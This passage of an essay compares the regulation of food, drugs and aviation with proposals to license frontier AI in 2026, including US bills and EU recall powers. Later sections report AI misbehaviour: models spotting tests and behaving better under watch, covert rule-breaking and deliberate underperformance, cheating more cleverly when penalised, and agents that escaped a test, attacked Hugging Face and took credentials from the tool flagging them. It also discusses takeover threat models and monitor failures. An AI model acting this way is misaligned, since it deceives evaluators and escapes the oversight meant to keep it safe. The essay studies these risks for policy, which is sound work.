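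The conference lasted less than a day. A committee of scientists then had seven months to study 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. They found no good reason for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked the government to keep investigating. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the research.

### Robert Kehoe's laboratory

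Robert Kehoe did much of this research. He was Ethyl's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati, where he headed a laboratory that GM, DuPont and Ethyl had paid for. In his early studies he compared men who handled the additive with other men at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead in the body was natural and, at those levels, fairly harmless. His critics pointed out that both groups worked in the same contaminated building. Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in the people there too, and took this as proof that he was right, although the villagers' food and utensils also contained lead.

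Such a comparison can't reveal much, just as Merck couldn't have learned much by testing Vioxx against a placebo that contained some Vioxx. Kehoe also argued that the body gets rid of lead as it takes it in, and that lead does no harm below a threshold. His experiments led doctors to diagnose lead poisoning in children only when their blood contained at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre. The threshold for action in the current American guideline is 3.5 micrograms.

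Regulators made matters worse in 1936, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol and described the fuel as entirely safe for motorists and the public.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, uncovered the mistake through his work on the age of the Earth. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he developed much cleaner methods, then used them to compare modern lead levels with older ones. In 1965 he argued, correctly, that the amount of lead in people was typical but not natural. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people's blood contained 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre before industry. The average for young American children in the mid-1970s was 16.5, about a thousand times as much.

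The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's article, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson says that Ethyl tried to buy him off with research money, and after he refused he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

### How leaded petrol ended

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to produce much less pollution, and GM chose to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which contain platinum that lead ruins. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a stake in the lead additive. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refineries to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages to protect public health. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976 and held that the agency could act before anyone had proved harm.

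Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. By 1996 the average for children had dropped from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. If Kehoe had been right that people got most of their lead from food and drink, removing it from petrol should have made much less difference.

Poorer countries kept using leaded petrol for much longer. The UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says that 117 countries still used it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. Light aircraft remain a source of lead pollution, according to *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*.

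McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, tried to estimate the damage to Americans' intelligence. They took national blood tests of small children from 1976 onwards, and used sales of leaded petrol to estimate the levels in earlier years. They then applied figures from studies in several countries on how many IQ points children lose at each level. The total for Americans alive in 2015 was:

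824 million IQ points ÷ 318 million people ≈ 2.6 points each

People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most IQ to lead, 5.9 points on average. These figures include lead from paint and pipes, and the exposure figures for years before 1976 are model estimates. Still, petrol was the main source in those decades, and the available blood tests leave little doubt that exposure was very high. A loss of a few points would be hard to notice in any one child, which is partly why the harm stayed hidden for so long.

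The estimates of deaths are less reliable. UNEP says that banning leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* that all sources of lead caused about 530,000 deaths in 1990, when much of the world still used leaded petrol. Both figures could be right only if deaths would have risen steeply without the ban. The 1990 figure may also be too low, since more recent estimates of deaths from lead are higher.

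Zhou and colleagues also found that deaths from lead rose to 900,000 by 2019. This may be partly because populations have grown and aged, since lead stays in the bones for years. But some of the ban's benefit has also been lost, even though the ban is still in place. Chen and colleagues report that in many poorer countries blood lead levels have stopped falling or begun to rise again, partly because of unsafe battery recycling.

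### Late lessons and false alarms

Food and medicine make humanity's record look better than cases such as leaded petrol do. The best-known attempt to learn from a larger set of cases is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. In the first volume, published in 2001, the agency examined 14 hazards, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. For each, it asked when the first credible warning came and what the authorities did about it. The 2013 volume added more cases, including leaded petrol.

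The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the first volume's cases. According to its *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, the preface added that a lack of political will to reduce hazards seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. That describes trans fat after 1990 quite well, but leaded petrol less well, because for 40 years hardly anyone outside the industry was producing information.

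The agency chose these cases because action came late, so they don't show how often that happens. They also leave out the opposite mistake, in which a government restricts something harmless. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency looked for such false alarms for the first volume and found none convincing enough to include.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more thoroughly in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and interviews with experts, and judged that only four were false alarms, including the American action against saccharin. This is quite a hard test, since the critics of regulation had in effect supplied the list. Hansen and Tickner presented this work in the agency's second volume,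 in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

A critic writing for Cambridge Network, a business group, objects to the study's definition of a false alarm. A case counted only if the government had taken preventive action and the researchers were, in their own judgement, highly confident that the risk was low. Many of the other 84 cases were real risks, but some were still undecided and may turn out to be false alarms. A real risk can also be too small to justify the government's response, as the Delaney clause showed. So the study is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it doesn't show that regulation is rarely excessive. It also can't measure how many patients died waiting for a useful drug.

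### Civil aviation

Airlines have a better record than food or medicine. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide had a one in 13.7 million chance of being killed each time they boarded a flight in 2018–22. In 1968–77 the chance was one in 350,000, about 39 times higher.

Aviation has nearly all the pressures towards safety that leaded petrol lacked. Crashes are obvious, and nobody can mistake the deaths for natural ones. Pilots share the passengers' risk, and frightened passengers can choose another airline. Flight recorders preserve evidence that the airline can't keep to itself. In the United States, crash investigators work for a separate agency from the one that writes the rules, so they can criticise the regulator.

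Even so, aviation safety has suffered when a company kept evidence private. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the plane's flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019. American officials let the plane keep flying after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second, after most other countries had.

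## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

American officials could ground the 737 MAX because airliners need their certificate to carry passengers, but no American law requires anyone's permission to release an AI model. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed to Congress an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment", as quoted by Carpenter and Ezell. That year Sam Altman asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could revoke their licences. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, joined these calls in October 2026.

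### What the phrase means

Drug approval combines compulsory tests with a veto based on the results. A regulator needs the tests to make an informed decision and the veto to enforce it. Many proposals described as an "FDA for AI" include only one of the two.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It argues that the FDA's methods are best suited to specific applications of AI. For example, a regulator can measure how often a program that looks for tumours in X-rays is right, because the program does only one task. The general model it is built on may have thousands of uses, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might do harm. For these models, the institute thinks the rules that protect the whole financial system from a bank's failure may be a better guide.

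The institute also points out that the FDA makes companies prove that a drug works, while AI policy has mostly been about harm. Without evidence of benefit, a regulator can't say whether a risk is worth taking. The criticism is fair, but a general model has no single purpose to test it against.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company held it back from general release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a change of attitude among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's dangers to national security. In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (quoted by the blogger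 stephenvantran, 2026). But Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that the review under discussion would not necessarily let the government block anything.

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke to him in the hours beforehand. Trump then postponed the signing, saying that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. The leaked draft was very unlikely to do that, because companies could refuse its request to give the government 90 days' access to their most powerful models before launch, and it forbade anyone to treat it as authority for a licensing system. The National Security Agency would also have done the testing in secret, whereas the FDA publishes its reviews and companies can challenge its decisions in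 court.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* summarises an order Trump signed on 2 June. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and the order again rules out compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the government stopped a model anyway. *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting, describes an export control directive that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. As with Massengill's elixir in 1937, officials had no direct power over a dangerous product, so they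 used a law written for something else. An approval law would at least have specified what Anthropic had to prove and to whom.

### The bills in Congress

According to Tam's *United States*, none of the federal proposals had become law by late November 2026. The main ones differ in who would examine a model and what would justify stopping it.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | When the government could stop it |
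|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy | Until the developer submits it for testing |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | If catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | If a judge agrees that a specified disaster is imminent |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | NSA | Until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, unless the NSA misses its deadline |
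| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Outside checkers | If the danger is serious and immediate |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover any developer whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A Senate draft from September 2026 would also let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

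The American AI Security Act, by the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, resembles drug approval more closely than the other 2026 bills do. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. American drug law had the same weakness until 1962, but Frances Kelsey could pause the deadline for thalidomide by ruling the application incomplete. The NSA would need a similar power, or enough staff to finish every review on time.

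Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government. CNA, citing Politico, reports that officials would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Kelsey could not have met such a standard for thalidomide, because her objections were about missing evidence.

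Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rules out the most blatant kind of bribery. But in the Gujarat experiment, auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, and the researchers also stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published only an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists compulsory safety plans, incident reports, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". That does not necessarily mean testers assigned by the government, and the difference could determine how useful the checks are.

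The FRONTIER Act had made the most progress. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the act's co-author, hoped for a hearing in November. The act grew out of a longer draft that Bullock considered the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws.

A new Congress may pass something stronger, but Trump can veto it. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports might attract enough Republicans. A licensing law probably wouldn't, unless a disaster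 changed the politics as Elixir Sulfanilamide did in 1937.

### Europe's power to recall

The European Union doesn't require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model either. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's October sales rate of $81 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion.

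These powers, like the FDA's before 1938, apply after a model has gone on sale, so they depend on the Commission finding out what went wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty to report incidents has important limits, and argues that regulators should interpret it broadly so that cases like the attack on Hugging Face are reported. Two other incidents, involving the software service RubyGems in May and an Australian government health portal in June, came to light only later.

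### Six conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of six features of the drug industry. In 2024, they asked how many of those features frontier AI shared.

A regulator needs an identifiable product. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of people. An AI model is harder to identify because its developer can retrain it, and a customer can adjust it or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes may give it new abilities. If one version turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would have to work out which others shared the fault. Legislators can set a threshold for regulation based on computing power or spending, but it will cover some harmless models and exclude some dangerous ones.

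A regulator also needs to know which firms to regulate, and frontier AI developers are easy to identify. Drug companies identify themselves when they patent a molecule. AI developers don't have to identify themselves, but training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can afford it. Many more companies deploy the models, and they often know less about them than the developers do. If a developer lets anyone download a model, the people who modify it may be impossible to trace.

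The biggest gap is the lack of tests that measure the risk. Doctors know that new drugs often damage the liver and how to detect the damage, and a trial includes enough patients to estimate how common it is. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of the probability that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but did not test for a fall in house prices as severe as the one that occurred. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

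In 2026 these tests were still missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensed private testers, says people can learn a lot by attacking a model but "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

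The AI Now Institute has a good reply, taken from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski. People knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Congress gave the FDA its first veto over drugs in 1938, a decade before the streptomycin trial that established randomized trials in medicine. Regulation could create a science of AI testing in the same way. But in 1938 the FDA could at least start with a crude test, giving the drug to animals. AI developers have no equally simple test for whether a model will stay under control. They have better tests for particular skills such as hacking, which may be why the NSA's review would concentrate on those skills.

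The testing itself must be visible too. A drug trial needs hospitals, doctors, patients and an ethics board, so a company can hardly run one in secret, though it can leave the results unpublished. An AI company can run thousands of tests overnight on its own computers and report only the reassuring results. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could change this if they saw everything, but the companies can still end their access. Close supervision can also require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

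Regulators also have to be able to see what is being developed. A company can't make much money from a secret drug, because doctors won't prescribe it and insurers won't pay for it, but an AI developer can benefit greatly from using a secret model internally. Training a frontier model requires a huge data centre, which regulators can look for, but a better training method could make a dangerous model cheaper to train and easier to hide.

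Finally, the FDA relies on a supporting industry of doctors, pharmacists and insurers, who stand between drug companies and patients. The number of companies working on any one disease is also manageable. AI has few companies too, but little of this supporting industry. According to the Washington Examiner, the best independent testing of AI models comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are meant to turn this work into a profession.

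Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions might not exist yet, but it was too early to say they never would. They saw weak enforcement and the lack of tests as the greatest obstacles. Enforcement looks somewhat easier now that bills name the agencies and their powers, but a law can't by itself produce a valid test.

### What testing costs

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government under voluntary agreements. It had completed 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026, according to Görgen. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Congress provided about $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The FDA's programme for human drugs costs more than $2 billion a year,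 and company fees cover much of that.

The comparison slightly overstates the FDA's resources for reviewing new drugs, because the agency also inspects factories and reviews hundreds of generic drugs. If CAISI examined 20 models a year, $100 million would give it $5 million for each, slightly more than the FDA charges to review one new drug. But the drug company has already paid for the trials, and the FDA knows what evidence it wants from them. CAISI would have to invent many of its tests while competing for staff with companies that can pay far more. Anthropic alone has promised to spend over $70 billion on computing in the next year, or about $100 million every thirteen hours.

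### Harm before release

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. An AI model can do harm before its developer has decided whether to release it, because someone may steal it or, as happened in July, it may break out of a test. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The NSA's review under the American AI Security Act would have come too late to prevent that damage.

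Since 1962, a company has had to show the FDA its animal results and its plans before giving a new drug to people. This requirement is a closer precedent for AI than the approval to sell a drug. The equivalent would be a check before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, and some recent proposals include one. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and use, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

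On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline of his own. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that it would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and would let the government block unsafe ones. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next. The outline goes further than the draft Anthropic was showing lawmakers in October. Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

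Before training, a regulator has no model to test, but it can examine the company's security and plans, and how the previous model behaved. This is more like licensing a laboratory than approving a drug. It would work badly if the new model suddenly gained an ability its predecessor lacked.

### Delay, incumbents and China

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". The history of drugs gives their view some support, since people probably died because approval was slow. If AI can help find new medicines, delaying it could also lead to deaths.

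How much a review delays progress depends on whether the delays add up from one model to the next. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and each waits 60 days for approval. Customers still get a new model every six months, each 60 days later than they would have without the review. The delays would add up if the developer needed the income or experience from one model before building the next. A queue at the regulator could also lengthen the wait from 60 days to a year.

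The newsletter writer amuseonx develops this last point in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. If only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months to get, the shortage works like a ban. A rich company can wait, but a new one may run out of money. Leading companies sometimes ask for regulation, which ought to make people suspicious. Altman wanted licences in 2023, Microsoft lobbied for them, and OpenAI's lobbyists have supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. Even the AI Now Institute concedes that the FDA's rules have reduced competition between drug companies.

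The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies from its hardest rules. Only developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire the licensed verifiers. A smaller company could therefore build a dangerous model with less supervision. The act would also require government auditors to check every year whether there are enough verifiers and whether new ones can enter the market.

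Foreign rivals are a harder problem. In May David Sacks warned that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and argued that America should strengthen its computer systems rather than restrain its companies. Strict rules don't always put a country at a disadvantage. Europe once had looser drug standards than the United States but later moved towards the American ones, and foreign companies still need FDA approval to sell drugs in America. But a foreign AI model, unlike a foreign drug, can harm Americans without entering the American market, because it can attack their computers from abroad. American approval would therefore protect people mainly from American models. That would still be useful, because the known break-ins of 2026 came from American companies, and the stronger defences Sacks wants would help against any attacker.

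### The AI that the FDA already regulates

Over the years, the FDA has authorised well over a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them software that analyses scans. It cleared more than nine in ten because it accepted that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, a route that usually doesn't require a clinical trial. The earlier device may itself have been cleared in the same way.

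For a program that measures the heart on a scan, comparison with an older program may be quite sufficient. But small differences can accumulate over a long chain. Suppose that each new program finds 98 per cent as many tumours as the one before, which sounds equivalent. After ten such steps the latest finds:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent as many as the original

Real programs have probably improved more often than they have worsened, but their public records may not show it. In 2025, Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices and found that only a little over half reported a clinical study of how well the device performed.

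The FDA has a sensible way to handle software updates. A manufacturer can describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. AI developers could use similar plans for routine improvements to a model.

Approving a new version by comparing it with the last one would be much riskier for frontier models, because the new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. The American AI Security Act would require another review after a "substantial" modification, which would give developers a reason to call each change minor. A developer that updated its model every few weeks could end up with a dangerous model through a series of changes, each too small to trigger a full review.

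## Whether advanced AI breaks the analogy

Advanced AI may lack three advantages that regulators of food and medicine had. Most of the rules for food and medicine, including drug approval, grew out of disasters that left plenty of people alive to change the law. Regulators could also rely on products behaving the same way in tests as in use, and they could take a bad product off the market.

### No second try

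Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would not survive their first mistake with superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at every kind of thinking. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Developers can correct a weak AI that turns out to have the wrong goals, but a strong enough AI could stop them. They therefore have to run all their experiments before the AI is able to take over, and no experiment reproduces the conditions it will be in afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't repair after launch.

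The history of food and medicine can't refute this argument. Even trans fat could not have killed everyone, so there were always people left to ban it. No history could include the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because nobody would survive to record it. We would see a long run of accidents that humanity survived whether an unrecoverable one is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

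But the argument assumes that the first serious failure is also the last. If harm comes in steps, people can learn from the early ones, and the AI break-ins of 2026 may be examples. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. That is alarming, but it also suggests that people may be able to recognise and survive early attempts.

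The companies did react. OpenAI paused some training and says it must keep its safeguards ahead of what its models can do, "including pacing capabilities when needed". But it was slow to notice the attack.

Warnings help only if people use them to make the next failure less likely or less severe. Suppose that 99 of every 100 losses of control are recoverable. The first is then very likely to be just a warning. But if nobody changes anything, the chance that at least one of the first 50 is unrecoverable is:

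1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

An AI may also be harder to correct than a medicine. Diethylene glycol did not become harder to detect after 1937, but Christiano says that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, as the milk producers of 1902 did, instead of stopping. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

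### A product that recognises the test

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. If shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research published an experiment on whether this ability affects behaviour. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In more than 180 situations unlike those in the training, the share of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

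A thirtyfold improvement would be an excellent result for a drug, but the researchers couldn't say how much of this one would carry over to real use. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited this reasoning to strengthen the suspicion, the models behaved better, and when they edited it to weaken the suspicion, the models behaved worse.

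The problem has since spoiled other tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, voiced such suspicions in about 13 per cent of the conversations in its automated safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that comes with the model) that Apollo had found nothing flagrantly wrong in early tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work.

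Companies and factories have long behaved better for inspectors, and the Peanut Corporation knew when its auditor was coming. Products can do this too. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas during training AI models learn to recognise tests even if nobody intends it.

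Medicine has a related problem. Patients and doctors may report better results if they know who got the real drug, so researchers tell neither group. AI developers are trying something similar. In December 2025 OpenAI described tests built from old ChatGPT conversations, in which a new model writes its own reply to a real user's message. These tests give the model few clues that it is being tested, but they can't show what it would do with a chance to seize control of a data centre, because that chance doesn't come up in ordinary conversations.

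Developers can also look inside the model, which no car inspector could do with a driver. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more, though generally no more than earlier models. The method is promising, but it works only if the researchers have found all the relevant patterns.

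### Three million clean runs

Even a model that never recognised a test could hide a rare failure. By the rule of three, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million runs, testers need:

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000 runs without a failure

That is about 21 times as many runs as Anthropic searched for break-ins. It is a realistic number, since the trial of Salk's polio vaccine involved more than a million children and software is much cheaper to test. But a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high. A model given a billion tasks a year would still fail 1,000 times. That may be tolerable if each failure deletes a file. If each failure were a catastrophe, keeping the yearly chance of one below 1 per cent would require a failure rate below one in 100 billion, and showing that the rate was that low would take about 300 billion runs without a failure.

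The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, as patients in a trial more or less are. Copies of one model are identical. Suppose that testers reach three million by running each of 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times. If the model always reacts to a scenario in the same way, they have learned only 3,000 separate things, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. If its reactions to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent runs:

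3,000,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 6,000

The testers can then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,000. Evaluation awareness makes this worse. If a model always recognises tests and behaves well during them, none of the runs are useful, as Merrell's studies of thalidomide provided no useful tests in women in early pregnancy.

Failures in use can also happen together. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, we would expect about one to join.

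Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, concluded that nobody could measure the reliability of flight software this way. Engineers instead combine separate safeguards. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 flights, all three will fail together only once in a billion flights. The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes lacked this kind of protection because it relied on a single sensor.

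An AI developer can likewise limit what an agent may do, block its internet access and have another system monitor it. Multiplying the probabilities that each safeguard fails is valid only if they fail independently. A monitor that runs the same model as the agent may miss the same things, and OpenAI's agents obtained the credentials for the tool that had flagged them.

Testers can improve their chances of finding bad behaviour by searching for it instead of sampling at random. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how close a model came to bad behaviour on each question in a small sample, then used the worst results to predict the model's behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many questions. But this method assumes that later questions resemble earlier ones, and a catastrophe might come from a situation that nobody thought to test.

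### Faster than the rules, and hard to recall

The FDA took nine years to turn the petition on trans fat into a labelling rule. Bakers' fat hardly changed in that time, so the rule still fitted the product. AI changes much faster. Anthropic found that new models had come out before its laboratory trial on biological weapons finished.

Progress could speed up further if AI takes over AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures come from ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI that can build its own successors. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave a similar warning, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to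 Halt AI Race Grow*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

Rules don't have to describe each new product, though. HACCP requires a meat plant to find its own hazards and check them, so it also covers products that don't exist yet. A rule requiring AI developers to contain their agents and report escapes could likewise apply to many successive models. But inspectors would have to understand the latest containment methods, which developers would probably understand before they did.

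An AI model can also be harder to recall than food or medicine. FDA inspectors prevented deaths in 1937 by recovering most of Massengill's elixir, and a contaminated hamburger that escapes a recall will be eaten or spoil. A model that is stolen, or that its developer lets anyone download, doesn't spoil or run out, and anyone who has it can make perfect copies.

While a model stays on its developer's computers, however, the developer can recall it faster than any drug and can correct it for every customer at once. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company did not have to retrieve copies from customers. Whether AI is easier or harder to recall than food therefore depends mostly on whether anyone else has the weights, which is a good reason to guard them.

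### The case that ordinary institutions will cope

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against treating AI as an exception. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

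Narayanan and Kapoor argue first that AI will spread slowly. An AI method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time, and the last takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and risks come from using AI rather than developing it, so slow adoption gives regulators time.

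Narayanan and Kapoor then separate an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a very capable AI will acquire power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting power. They would use methods from ordinary engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. They expect companies to use these methods mostly out of self-interest, because an AI that nobody can control makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

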